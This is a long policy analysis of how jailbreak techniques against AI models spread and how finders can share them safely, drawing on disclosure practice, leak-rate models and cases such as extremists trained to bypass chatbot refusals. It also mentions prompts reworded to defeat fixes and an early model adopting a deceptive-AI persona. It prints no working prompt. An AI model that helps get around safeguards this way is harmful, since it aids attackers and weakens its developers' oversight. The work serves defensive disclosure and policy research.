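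OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme relies heavily on identity. To use OpenAI's models for defensive work that the standard safeguards might interrupt, individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply for a whole team. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets users get exemptions from some cyber safeguards. For example, Claude Opus 5 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, but by default it blocks the same work on compiled programs, which attackers more often examine.

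Defenders have to know about these programmes and apply before they need them. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi understood from reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had tried to respond to an attack with the ordinary commercial version of Claude. He was surprised that it had not obtained an exemption. If he is right, an organisation with an obvious need lacked the access Anthropic had designed for such organisations. A fast route for emergencies would help, though attackers would try to use it by pretending to be victims.

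For Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose organisations mainly by the software they maintain. Nolan lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with access to Mythos Preview. Roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to scan their own systems and open-source code. This is a sensible way to choose recipients by need, since a flaw in their software could affect millions of people. But 50 organisations may employ hundreds of thousands of people, so the number of people with access to the model matters more than the number of partners.

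A government can also choose the recipients. OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to users whom the White House had specifically approved, according to *GPT-5.6*, a review of the model's safety documentation. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were working with the government on a repeatable process for future releases. A government can check applicants against intelligence that no company has. But it also has its own political and commercial interests, so a rejected applicant may be unable to tell whether security was the reason. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make this easier to judge.

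### Access can be revoked, knowledge cannot

A developer that gives someone access to a less restricted model still controls the computers that run it, so the developer can monitor what the person does, tighten the safeguards and close the account. Access can end quickly, as it did in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 for every partner to comply with the export controls. Nobody can withdraw a jailbreak in this way once 50 people have read it.

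Access can still produce knowledge that the developer can't take back. Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A partner that loses access to the model still knows about the vulnerabilities it has found. Vetting therefore has to cover what users might learn while they have access, and a developer should choose partners carefully even if it can remove them later.

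A finder can sometimes let a recipient test a jailbreak without sharing the prompt. If a government institute wants to know whether a jailbreak works on chemistry questions, for example, it can choose the questions, and the finder can run them with the jailbreak and return the results. This works for measuring how serious the jailbreak is, but not for building a defence against it.

Physical controls are less helpful for jailbreaks, because a person who sees a short prompt on a supervised screen can photograph or remember it. ITPro reports that Apple's research iPhones had to stay on participants' premises, a rule that is workable for a device with a serial number.

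### The H5N1 papers

The best-known attempt to share dangerous research only with approved people ended before anyone had approved a recipient. In 2011, two teams altered H5N1 bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

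The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on research that could be misused, reviewed both papers. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government agreed, and said it was working on a way to give those details to people with a legitimate need. *Science* indicated that its decision would depend on seeing a clear plan for sharing the details.

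Many people had such a need. Health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating wanted to watch for the same mutations in local birds, and researchers around the world wanted to test their vaccines. Someone would have had to decide which of them qualified, and other countries would have found it hard to accept a list drawn up by the United States alone.

The World Health Organization held a meeting on the papers in Geneva in February 2012. The participants, mostly flu specialists, concluded that redacting the two papers was not workable. They did not think anyone could quickly set up a system to decide who would hold the details and on what conditions others could see them. They preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay.

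The law also made it harder to share details with selected recipients. US export controls exempt openly published research, but details withheld from a paper might not qualify, so sending them to a laboratory abroad could require a licence. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. If a US federal agency held the details, people could request them under freedom-of-information law.

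In March 2012 the NSABB reviewed revised versions of the papers and voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's, and by 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. One consideration was the lack of a practical system for restricted sharing. But the board also had new information about the risks and benefits, including a clearer account of how dangerous Fouchier's virus was to ferrets, so it might have changed its mind anyway. Both papers were published by the end of June.

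The board had asked for a compromise between publication and secrecy, but no institution could carry it out. For jailbreaks, someone would need to settle the list of recipients, the storage arrangements and the legal questions before a dangerous technique is discovered. Trying to settle them in the few weeks before a planned publication is likely to fail in the same way.

Jailbreaks of hosted models are easier to handle than the H5N1 details in one respect, because one company can usually fix the model. The finder can start by telling only that company, and the details need to stay secret only until the fix. No company could protect the world's population against a new strain of flu, and the H5N1 details might have stayed dangerous for years. A jailbreak of a highly capable open-weight model would be closer to the H5N1 case, because many defenders might need to know about it and nobody could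 update all the existing copies.

### Pliny's invitation

Pliny is known for posting jailbreaks publicly, often soon after a model's release. But on 24 July 2026 he announced that he had a universal jailbreak and would not release it. He invited experts to contact him instead.

Pliny's reputation makes the July claim plausible but does not prove it. When he posted an alleged bypass of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said it had found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. The July claim is best treated as unverified unless a developer or an independent evaluator has confirmed it by testing the technique.

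If the jailbreak is real, Pliny was probably right to withhold it, but an open invitation is a risky way to find recipients. It attracts anyone who claims to be an expert, including people who want the jailbreak for bad reasons. Pliny, a pseudonymous hacker who might fail a company's identity check himself, then has to vet them through private messages. He would be in the same position as the finder with 1,000 applicants, probably with weaker screening.

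Pliny could avoid much of this by choosing whom to approach. He should first contact the developers of the affected models, using contact details he has looked up himself, not ones from a message claiming to be from their staff. A government institute such as AISI could then confirm that the jailbreak works by giving him its own test questions to run, without receiving the prompt. If he ran them on a hosted model, the developer might already have the jailbreak in its logs, and he would only need to tell the developer where to look.

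## How jailbreak knowledge spreads and what slows it

A finder who tells someone about a jailbreak has to rely on that person to keep it secret, and then on everyone that person tells. The finder can vet only the first recipient, and may never learn that this person told anyone else.

### Why control weakens after the first transfer

Text is easy to copy, and copying it leaves the original in place. The finder of a jailbreak therefore has no way to notice when a recipient forwards it, whereas laboratory staff may notice that a stolen virus sample is missing from the freezer. People can also memorize a short prompt. If a prompt is too long to memorize, they can usually remember the idea behind it and write a new one.

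Nobody can verify deletion either, so the finder has to rely on the recipient's promise. Even an honest recipient may delete the file but forget copies in an email archive, an automatic backup, or the logs of an AI company whose model they tested the prompt on. Asking recipients to delete what they no longer need is still worthwhile, because it leaves fewer copies to steal.

Warnings tend to get lost as people pass a jailbreak on. The finder tells the first recipient why the technique is dangerous and who must not see it, but the third or fourth recipient may get only the prompt and a note that it's interesting.

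### Routes of onward spread

Recipients often forward jailbreak findings for good reasons. Amazon's findings about Fable 5 reached the White House, then Anthropic, then Katie Moussouris, who described them to the *Atlantic* and in her own article. By 16 June 2026, four days after the export controls, Willison was quoting both accounts on his blog. Nobody seems to have acted in bad faith. The technique was probably harmless, but a dangerous one could have spread the same way, because each person had a sensible reason to tell the next.

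Others pass on jailbreaks for money or attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from Anthropic that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well. They also say that many jailbreakers publish on X rather than accept a developer's terms.

Hackers can steal a jailbreak from a recipient. In 2025, hackers broke into servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing internal documents, at dozens of government agencies and companies. A recipient might well keep a confidential jailbreak report on such a server.

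One post on social media or a messaging app can reach thousands of people. DW reports that two researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that fights online threats, found extremists on Telegram sharing prompts and links to chatbot conversations, and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

Jailbreaks are especially hard to remove from code repositories such as GitHub, because other users can copy a whole project to their own accounts, and deleting a file from the current version usually leaves it in the project's history.

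Researchers who study jailbreaks can also spread them. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, analysed 1,405 jailbreak prompts from websites, forums and chat servers, and put their data and code on GitHub. Some came from servers that people join through an invitation link. Publishing them together helped other researchers but also saved attackers the trouble of joining each server.

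Published text can also enter the training data of later models. Willison quotes an example from Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Opus 4. An early version of the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because its training data included transcripts that Anthropic had released with a research paper. Further training mostly removed the behaviour.

Those transcripts were not a jailbreak, so the case only shows that publishing text about how models misbehave can affect later models. A model trained on jailbreak papers might explain the techniques to a user who has never read them, or help write new variants. Its developer could also use the papers to train it to resist those techniques.

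Anthropic now adds "canary strings" to the transcripts it releases. These distinctive sequences of characters let developers find the documents and exclude them from training data. They work only if developers look for them and people who copy the text keep them. Someone who quotes a paragraph in a blog post will probably omit the string.

### The chance that someone leaks

A simple formula shows how the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients and with time. Suppose that n people hold a jailbreak and that each has the same chance q of leaking it in any year. One person keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − q. If they act independently, all n keep it for t years with probability (1 − q)^(nt), so the chance of at least one leak is:

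1 − (1 − q)^(nt)

The table uses q = 2%, an invented figure that would describe quite reliable people.

| Recipients | 3 weeks | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 2.3% | 10% | 33% | 70% |
| 100 | 11% | 40% | 87% | 99.8% |

The risk depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years, so 20 people keeping a secret for three months create the same risk as five people keeping it for a year. A finder who cannot reduce the number of recipients can therefore get the same benefit by shortening how long the secret must be kept.

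The estimated chance of a leak depends on what the finder counts as a recipient. If the 20 recipients are companies and each shows the jailbreak to ten employees, n is 200, and the chance within a year rises from 33% to 98%.

The formula assumes that leaks are independent. If all 20 recipients read the report on the same server, one break-in exposes it even if every recipient is discreet. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak. If one recipient has a legal duty to report to a government, that recipient's q may be close to 100%, and the other 19 then add little to the overall chance of a leak. q is also unlikely to stay constant over time. People may be most tempted to talk in the first few days, or after they change jobs and no longer feel bound by an old promise.

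### How far a leak travels

A leak to one trusted colleague is very different from a leak to a public forum. Suppose that each person who has the jailbreak tells R others on average. Then n recipients tell nR people, who tell nR² more, and so on. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the expected total is:

n / (1 − R)

With 20 recipients and R = 0.5, the rounds are 20, 10, 5 and so on, and the total approaches 40. With R = 0.9, it approaches 200. When R is above 1, each round is larger than the last and the formula no longer applies. If R = 2, about 41,000 people have the jailbreak after ten rounds of forwarding.

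In this model, nobody hears the secret twice and there are always new people to tell. In reality, growth slows as the interested people run out. Even when R is above 1, a chain can also die out early if the first few people happen to keep quiet.

A more serious problem is that R is an average, and people differ widely in how many others they tell. If 99 of every 100 holders tell nobody and the other one posts the jailbreak where 500 people read it, R is 5, high enough to expect rapid spread from the start. Yet there is an 82% chance that none of the original 20 recipients posts it and it goes no further.

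Online communities partly fit this pattern. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing and improving prompts for more than 100 days, and the busiest spread 36 prompts across three chat servers. For a finder, a recipient with a large audience is therefore a greater concern than one who might confide in a friend.

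R can also fall after a fix. Few people pass on a prompt that no longer works, so a developer that repairs its model quickly may stop the spread after one or two rounds of sharing.

### Jailbreaks in online communities

The study covers December 2022 to December 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release, and is now mainly of historical interest. Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Users had labelled 1,405 of these as jailbreaks.

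Many of the jailbreak prompts were variations on one another, so the researchers sorted them by similarity of wording and found 131 groups. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups appeared in two sources, involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger groups averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days.

These lifetimes run from a group's first appearance to its last, so they measure how long people kept sharing the prompts, not how long the prompts worked. Part of the difference also comes from group size, since a group with more prompts will usually have a longer gap between its first and last. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts attract more sharing and more variants. This is plausible, but the lifetimes alone don't prove it.

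Prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One group of prompts that started on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Its users had explicitly asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, because they wanted to avoid detection. This request among strangers, with no contract or penalty behind it, may have kept the prompts off other platforms for more than three months.

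These users kept the technique secret for the same reason as a finder observing an embargo, except that they were hiding it from the people who could fix it.

According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), the website JailbreakChat accepted prompts from the public, vetted them briefly and ranked them by users' votes. People could change their votes when a prompt stopped working, so a visitor could start with the most popular current prompts instead of testing dozens of failures.

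OpenAI's fixes made most of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues tested much less effective, although the text was still online. On the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023, 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. Light rewording brought the best prompts back to a high success rate, so the fixes had stopped particular wordings more than the underlying methods.

A newer study, *PrompTrend* (2025), found that 42.9% of the jailbreaks it tracked had appeared on Discord before any other place the researchers watched, and attributed this to fast conversation and light moderation. A prompt could still have circulated privately for months beforehand. Jailbreaks from Discord succeeded in only 2.8% of tests, those from Reddit in 2.1% and those from GitHub in 1.3%. Shen and colleagues had found an average success rate of 69% on GPT-3.5 for prompts from the largest groups.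 The two studies used different models and methods, so the gap between their results isn't a reliable measure of progress, but the low figures suggest that just copying a public prompt had become a poor way to attack a leading model.

### Boko Haram's training sessions

Accounts from former members of Boko Haram show that people learn jailbreaks in person as well as on public forums. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 of these former members. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that foreign jihadists, including some with links to Islamic State, visited the group's camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders to use AI models and get around the models' safeguards. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026)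 describes dozens of members around a big screen, with laptops that already had encryption software installed.

Former members said that after the trainers left, they could still ask them for help when a model refused a request, and that they switched to another account when a company blocked one. Fixing one technique would do little against people with this kind of support, because they could ask for a new one.

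Both of the group's main factions also set up dedicated AI units. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to pass their questions to a commander or a specialist, so few people had the skill. The specialists trained others, so the organisation could keep the skill if it lost a member.

The evidence comes from former members, who may misremember or exaggerate. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* quotes Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, who said the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own research. He expects AI to make such groups better at what they already do, not to give them new kinds of attack. Juelich's study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's abilities or test whether the group's methods would defeat the latest safeguards.

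Even so, the accounts are a reason not to rely on public monitoring. Someone watching Reddit and Discord would not have seen a lesson taught in a camp in north-east Nigeria, and a takedown request could not have removed it. It is unclear where the trainers learned their techniques, so the case is better evidence of how knowledge moves within such a network than of whether researchers' publications supply it.

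### Leaks from Microsoft's partner programme

Software security offers better evidence about what happens when vetted recipients are bound by contract to keep a secret. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given selected security companies that sign a non-disclosure agreement early technical details of flaws in Microsoft's products, so that they can protect their customers sooner.

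On 13 March 2012, Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two days later, it learned that code that exploited the flaw was public. Wee (2012), in *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020*, wrote for Microsoft that the code appeared to match what partners in the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) had received. The code could crash a computer, but Microsoft knew of no public code that could take control of one.

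SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* explains how suspicion fell on the programme. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised his own code in the leak. He had given it to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to software makers. ZDI denied leaking it, and the code contained markers that Microsoft's security team used. In May, *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that Microsoft had expelled the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech Technologies for breaking its NDA.

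Microsoft never publicly proved a leak in the later cases. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) says Microsoft reportedly suspected a Chinese group of using the programme to learn about flaws in its Exchange email software. Hackers used those flaws against tens of thousands of organisations in 2021.

The suspected leak in 2025 involved a flaw in SharePoint. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, Microsoft notified MAPP partners of the flaw on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Attacks began on 7 July, and Microsoft attributed them to Chinese hackers. Dustin Childs of ZDI thought someone in the programme had most likely used the information to build the attack.

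A leak is plausible because the first notice went out 13 days before the attacks. The dates also fit theft from Microsoft or a partner, or independent rediscovery. FDD, a Washington think tank that wants other American companies to exclude Chinese firms from similar programmes, says Microsoft's response appears to confirm that Beijing was passing MAPP information to hackers. But a company can sensibly close a possible leak without knowing that it caused the attacks.

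Microsoft restricted the programme in July 2025. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that the restrictions apply to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Windows Central says that these partners now get a general written description instead of exploit code, and get it when the fix comes out, no longer before.

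This response is sensible because it doesn't depend on establishing who leaked. Even if a partner passes everything to its government, hackers gain little that they couldn't soon work out from the fix. But customers of honest Chinese security companies now have to wait longer for protection.

The same approach would work for a jailbreak. If a finder doubts whether a company can keep a method secret, the finder can wait until the first developer has built a fix, then offer the company a general description of the weakness. However, the company's own model may remain vulnerable in the meantime.

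### What each control can do

A control can deter people from leaking, detect a leak, or undo some of the damage. Most do only one of these well.

| Control | Deters a leak | Detects a leak | Undoes a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Light Protocol label | Among honest recipients | No | No |
| NDA | Among recipients with something to lose | No | No |
| Compartments | No, but fewer people are able to leak | Narrows the list of suspects | No |
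| Individually marked copies | If recipients know about them | Identifies the copy, if the marks survive | No |
| Supervised viewing | Stops bulk copying | Sometimes | No |
| Takedown request | Very little | No | Partly, by removing the easiest copies |

The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels that security teams put on sensitive information to show how widely recipients may share it. The current version, published by FIRST, an international association of these teams, has five labels. RED is for the individual recipients only. AMBER+STRICT allows sharing with people in the recipient's organisation who need to know, and AMBER also allows sharing with its clients who need to know. GREEN allows sharing within the wider security community, and CLEAR has no limit.

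The labels prevent misunderstandings, such as a recipient assuming that a report is fine to mention at a conference, but they have no legal force of their own and don't stop a malicious recipient. For a dangerous jailbreak reported to a developer, AMBER+STRICT is better than RED, because the person who receives a RED report can't show it to the engineers who have to build the fix. Plain AMBER is risky if the recipient is a cloud company, which could share the report with thousands of clients. The finder can also label each part separately, with CLEAR for the fact that a jailbreak exists and AMBER+STRICT for the prompt.

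An NDA adds a penalty for leaking, which deters a company that values its reputation or its place in a programme. It didn't deter DPTech, whose motive remains unknown. An NDA also doesn't override a recipient's legal duty to report to a government.

Another way to limit leaks is to give each person only the part of the jailbreak they need. A chemist can check whether a model's answer is accurate without seeing the prompt, and a press officer doesn't need to see the prompt or the answer. In the earlier example, if only five of the 20 people have the full method, the chance that someone leaks it within a year falls from 33% to 10%. But somebody has to see the full method to fix the flaw, and a two-line prompt is too short to divide into useful parts.

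The finder makes marked copies by wording each recipient's version slightly differently, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. If either of two wordings will do at five places in the text, the finder can make 2^5, or 32, versions, which is enough for 20 recipients. But two recipients who compare their copies can see where they differ, and if they mix the two, the result might match an innocent third recipient's copy. Twenty such places give about a million versions, which makes a false match unlikely.

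The finder has to check that every marked version still works, or the developer will receive a useless test case. A leaker can also remove the marks by rewording the whole prompt or passing on only the idea. Marked copies therefore work best against people who are careless or don't know about the marks. The markers in the 2012 code pointed to Microsoft, but not necessarily to one partner. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak* notes that the company would not explain how it had identified DPTech. Its silence was probably wise. Recipients should know that a finder marks copies, since this deters them from leaking, but they should not know where the marks are.

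The developer of a hosted model can also detect leaks in a way most software makers can't, because attackers have to send the jailbreak to the developer's own computers. If the developer keeps records of prompts, it can search them for the reported one. A match from an unknown account may mean that someone leaked the jailbreak or found it independently. If the match contains one recipient's marked wording, a leak is much more likely.

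Supervised viewing is more useful for a database of thousands of prompts, or a program that generates them, than for a single short prompt, which a visitor could memorise. The visitor can run tests on the owner's computer and leave with only the results.

After a jailbreak prompt leaks, people can ask the site hosting it to take it down. Shen and colleagues told the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT about jailbreaks posted there, and its security team began investigating. Removing a popular post makes the prompt harder to find, which can matter a great deal in the few days before a fix. Removal doesn't stop people who have already copied the text, and a public demand for it may lead more people to copy the prompt. A private request to the host is therefore usually better than a public complaint about the leak.

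None of these controls can make a leaked jailbreak secret again. Fixing the model comes closest to undoing a leak, because it makes every copy of the jailbreak less useful.

### Permanent secrecy or delay

Controls on sharing should usually aim to delay the spread of a jailbreak until the developer has fixed it. In the two best-documented MAPP cases, preventing the leak would have been better, but its timing mattered more than whether it happened. In 2012, the leaked code became public after the fix, so Microsoft's customers could protect themselves by installing an update. In 2025, attacks began before a fix was available, and dozens of organisations suffered break-ins.

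Delay is also much easier to achieve. Twenty recipients, each with a 2% yearly chance of leaking, have about a 98% chance of keeping a secret for three weeks, roughly the time Anthropic took to build its classifier for the Amazon technique. They have only a 30% chance of keeping it for three years. A finder is also more likely to agree to secrecy that has an end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to agreements that silence people indefinitely, but say that software researchers traditionally accepted embargoes of a few months.

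The case for longer secrecy is that jailbreak fixes are often incomplete. Some prompts that OpenAI blocked in 2023 worked again after being reworded, and a method that one developer has dealt with may still work on another company's model. This is a good reason to test the fix against variants before ending the embargo, and to leave the working prompt out of the publication. It is a weaker reason to keep the general weakness secret for years, because other developers need to know about it and it will probably get out anyway.

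Some information, such as a jailbroken model's instructions for making a chemical weapon, warrants permanent secrecy. Jailbreaks that have no remedy or that work on open-weight models are harder cases, because there is no fix to wait for. In these cases, the finder should tell as few people as possible and agree on a date to review the decision.

Even a very small group may not keep a jailbreak secret. If five people each have a 2% chance of leaking it in any year, there is a 64% chance of at least one leak over ten years. To bring that below 5%, each person's yearly chance would have to be about 0.1%, and nobody can measure whether a person is that reliable. A developer that knows of a dangerous jailbreak it can't fix should therefore plan for a leak, for example by restricting who can use the model's most dangerous capabilities before the technique becomes public.

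## How coordinated disclosure works and where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

If a flaw only has to stay secret until the developer fixes it, someone has to decide how long the developer gets. People in software security have argued about this for more than thirty years, and most now accept coordinated disclosure, with a private report first and publication later. Much of this process suits jailbreaks too. The final stage is the hardest to copy, because a software flaw is usually either fixed or not, whereas a jailbreak may still work after an attempted fix, only less often.

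### From secrecy to deadlines

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has received reports of software flaws and worked with the affected companies since 1988. In its early years it kept details secret until a patch was ready, which gave companies little reason to hurry. During the 1990s, researchers tired of waiting began posting full details to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Companies found these flaws harder to ignore, but attackers learned of them on the same day.

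In 2000, CERT/CC adopted a compromise under which it published flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, later made 90 days the best-known deadline. Two international standards describe the software maker's side of the process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and fixing the flaws in between.

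Project Zero has changed its policy several times on when to publish details of a flaw after a fix. In 2020 it waited the full 90 days even if the patch came early. From 2021 it followed a "90+30" rule, which gave users another 30 days to install the patch if the company met the 90-day deadline. Willis (2021), explaining that rule for Project Zero, still thought that publishing technical details helped defenders more than attackers, but acknowledged others' concerns about opportunistic attacks soon after publication.

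In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that the team would now publish each flaw 90 days after it was reported, whether or not it had been fixed. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose a researcher finds that opening a malformed image in a photo program lets an attacker take over the computer. She sends the software maker the image, the program's version number and a description of what happens. The maker acknowledges the report, and an engineer opens the image in the same version. A program usually handles the same file the same way, so a few tries will normally show whether the researcher is right.

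The engineer rates the flaw's severity, finds the faulty code and writes a patch. He checks that the image no longer works and that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The researcher may test it as well, since she knows the flaw best. The maker then releases the patch with an advisory, which often carries a number from the public CVE catalogue of software flaws and credits the researcher by name.

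Project Zero's rules show how much the publication date can vary. If a flaw in one program was patched on day 47 and a flaw in another on day 83, the 90+30 policy put their details out 30 days after each patch, on days 77 and 113. Under the new policy, both come out on day 90, so users of the first program get 43 days to install the patch and users of the second get only seven. Once the limit drops to 60 days, the second flaw would become public 23 days before its patch.

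Software makers don't always answer vulnerability reports. The Zero Day Initiative normally allows 120 days for a fix but may publish 15 business days after its first attempt at contact if nobody responds, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022). Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws its models find in other people's software. From January 2027, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence and to publish after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. Full technical details generally follow 30 days after the patch.

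OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no disclosure deadline by default, though OpenAI reserves the right to publish in the public interest. This is easier on volunteers who maintain software in their spare time, but it gives unresponsive companies less reason to reply.

When attackers are already using a flaw, the usual limit drops to about a week, because secrecy no longer keeps the flaw from those attackers and defenders need to know what to look for. Anthropic's target is seven days, with a possible seven-day extension if the maintainer is working on a fix. Governments may need to know even sooner. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure group disclose.io, describes European Union rules due to take effect on 11 September 2026. They will require manufacturers to give an early warning of an exploited flaw within 24 hours, a fuller notification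 within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure.

### Do deadlines speed up fixes?

The best-known evidence that publicity speeds up fixes comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly companies patched flaws before and after the flaws became public. They found that disclosure raised the probability of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Companies also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects patched faster than companies with closed code.

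The figure describes a rate, so the number of days saved depends on how slow the company already was. If each unpatched flaw had a constant 1% chance of being patched each day, half would be patched after 69 days. At 2.5% a day, that would take 28 days. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), estimated that immediate disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days.

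These flaws weren't kept secret or made public at random, so the comparison depends on adjusting for other differences between them. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analysed data from the same group and found that, before any adjustment, companies took longer to patch the public flaws. This may be because researchers tend to report the worst flaws privately and companies fix those first.

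After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog concluded that private reporting makes patches about 35% slower, but its own results seem to show the opposite. The model estimates how quickly patches arrive, and its average effect for private reports is positive, which would mean faster patches. The model also fits the data poorly, so it is weak evidence for either side.

A deadline is only a threat to publish, which may work differently from publication itself. Google (2015) counted 154 flaws reported by Project Zero that companies had fixed, 85% of them within 90 days. Of the 73 reported and fixed after 1 October 2014, 95% were fixed within that time. Both figures leave out flaws that were still unfixed, so they overstate the policy's success. Security Magazine's *Google Announce's Project Zero's Full 90-Day Disclosure Policy* (2020) reports that the share fixed on time had reached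 97.7% by January 2020.

These figures suggest that 90 days was realistic, but without a comparison group of similar flaws reported with no deadline, they don't establish whether the deadline made repairs faster. Some of the speed may also have come from delaying other repairs. Software makers told Project Zero that an overly aggressive deadline would push them to fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones reported by others.

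### How AI is straining embargoes

A 90-day embargo makes sense if other people probably won't find the flaw in that time. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* says that Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, was the eleventh person in six weeks to report a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company's bug bounty now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Part of that increase may reflect a larger total number of reports, so a given flaw isn't necessarily 15 times as likely to have a second finder.

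Embargoes can also fail quickly. In 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag with the organisations that package Linux for users. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. None of those organisations had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Anand used a language model to do this for the web framework React and had a working exploit in 30 minutes, where experienced specialists used to need days. This is why Project Zero no longer delays disclosure by an extra month after a patch. Silvanovich argues that the delay created "a false sense of secrecy".

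Rediscovery is a reason to shorten embargoes, as in the earlier exposure calculation, but maintainers also have far more flaws to fix than before. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted about 1,500 high-severity and critical flaws reported by 21 organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

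Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, or about 12% of those reported. Some reports were only days old, and some may be wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 without an independent check. Even so, finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects maintainers to "burn out and give up" under the new 30-day deadlines.

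A short deadline protects users only if someone has time to write the patch, and Anthropic has had to be flexible about its own. When it announced its 30-day limit, it gave maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had already passed the old 90-day limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

### The same report for a jailbreak

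A researcher who finds a jailbreak for a hosted model can still report it privately, but the developer may have no one to read the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence of chemical-weapon instructions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say he got only an automated reply.

Reproducing the jailbreak is harder than opening an image. A model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. If a jailbreak works 20% of the time, an engineer who tries it five times has a 33% chance of seeing only failures, and may then reject a valid report. With 20 tries, the chance falls to about 1%. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks for enough detail to replicate a jailbreak. For a technique that works only sometimes, this should include the exact model and settings, the number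 of tries and the number of successes. *Position* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standardised reports for AI flaws, partly to make the flaws easier to reproduce.

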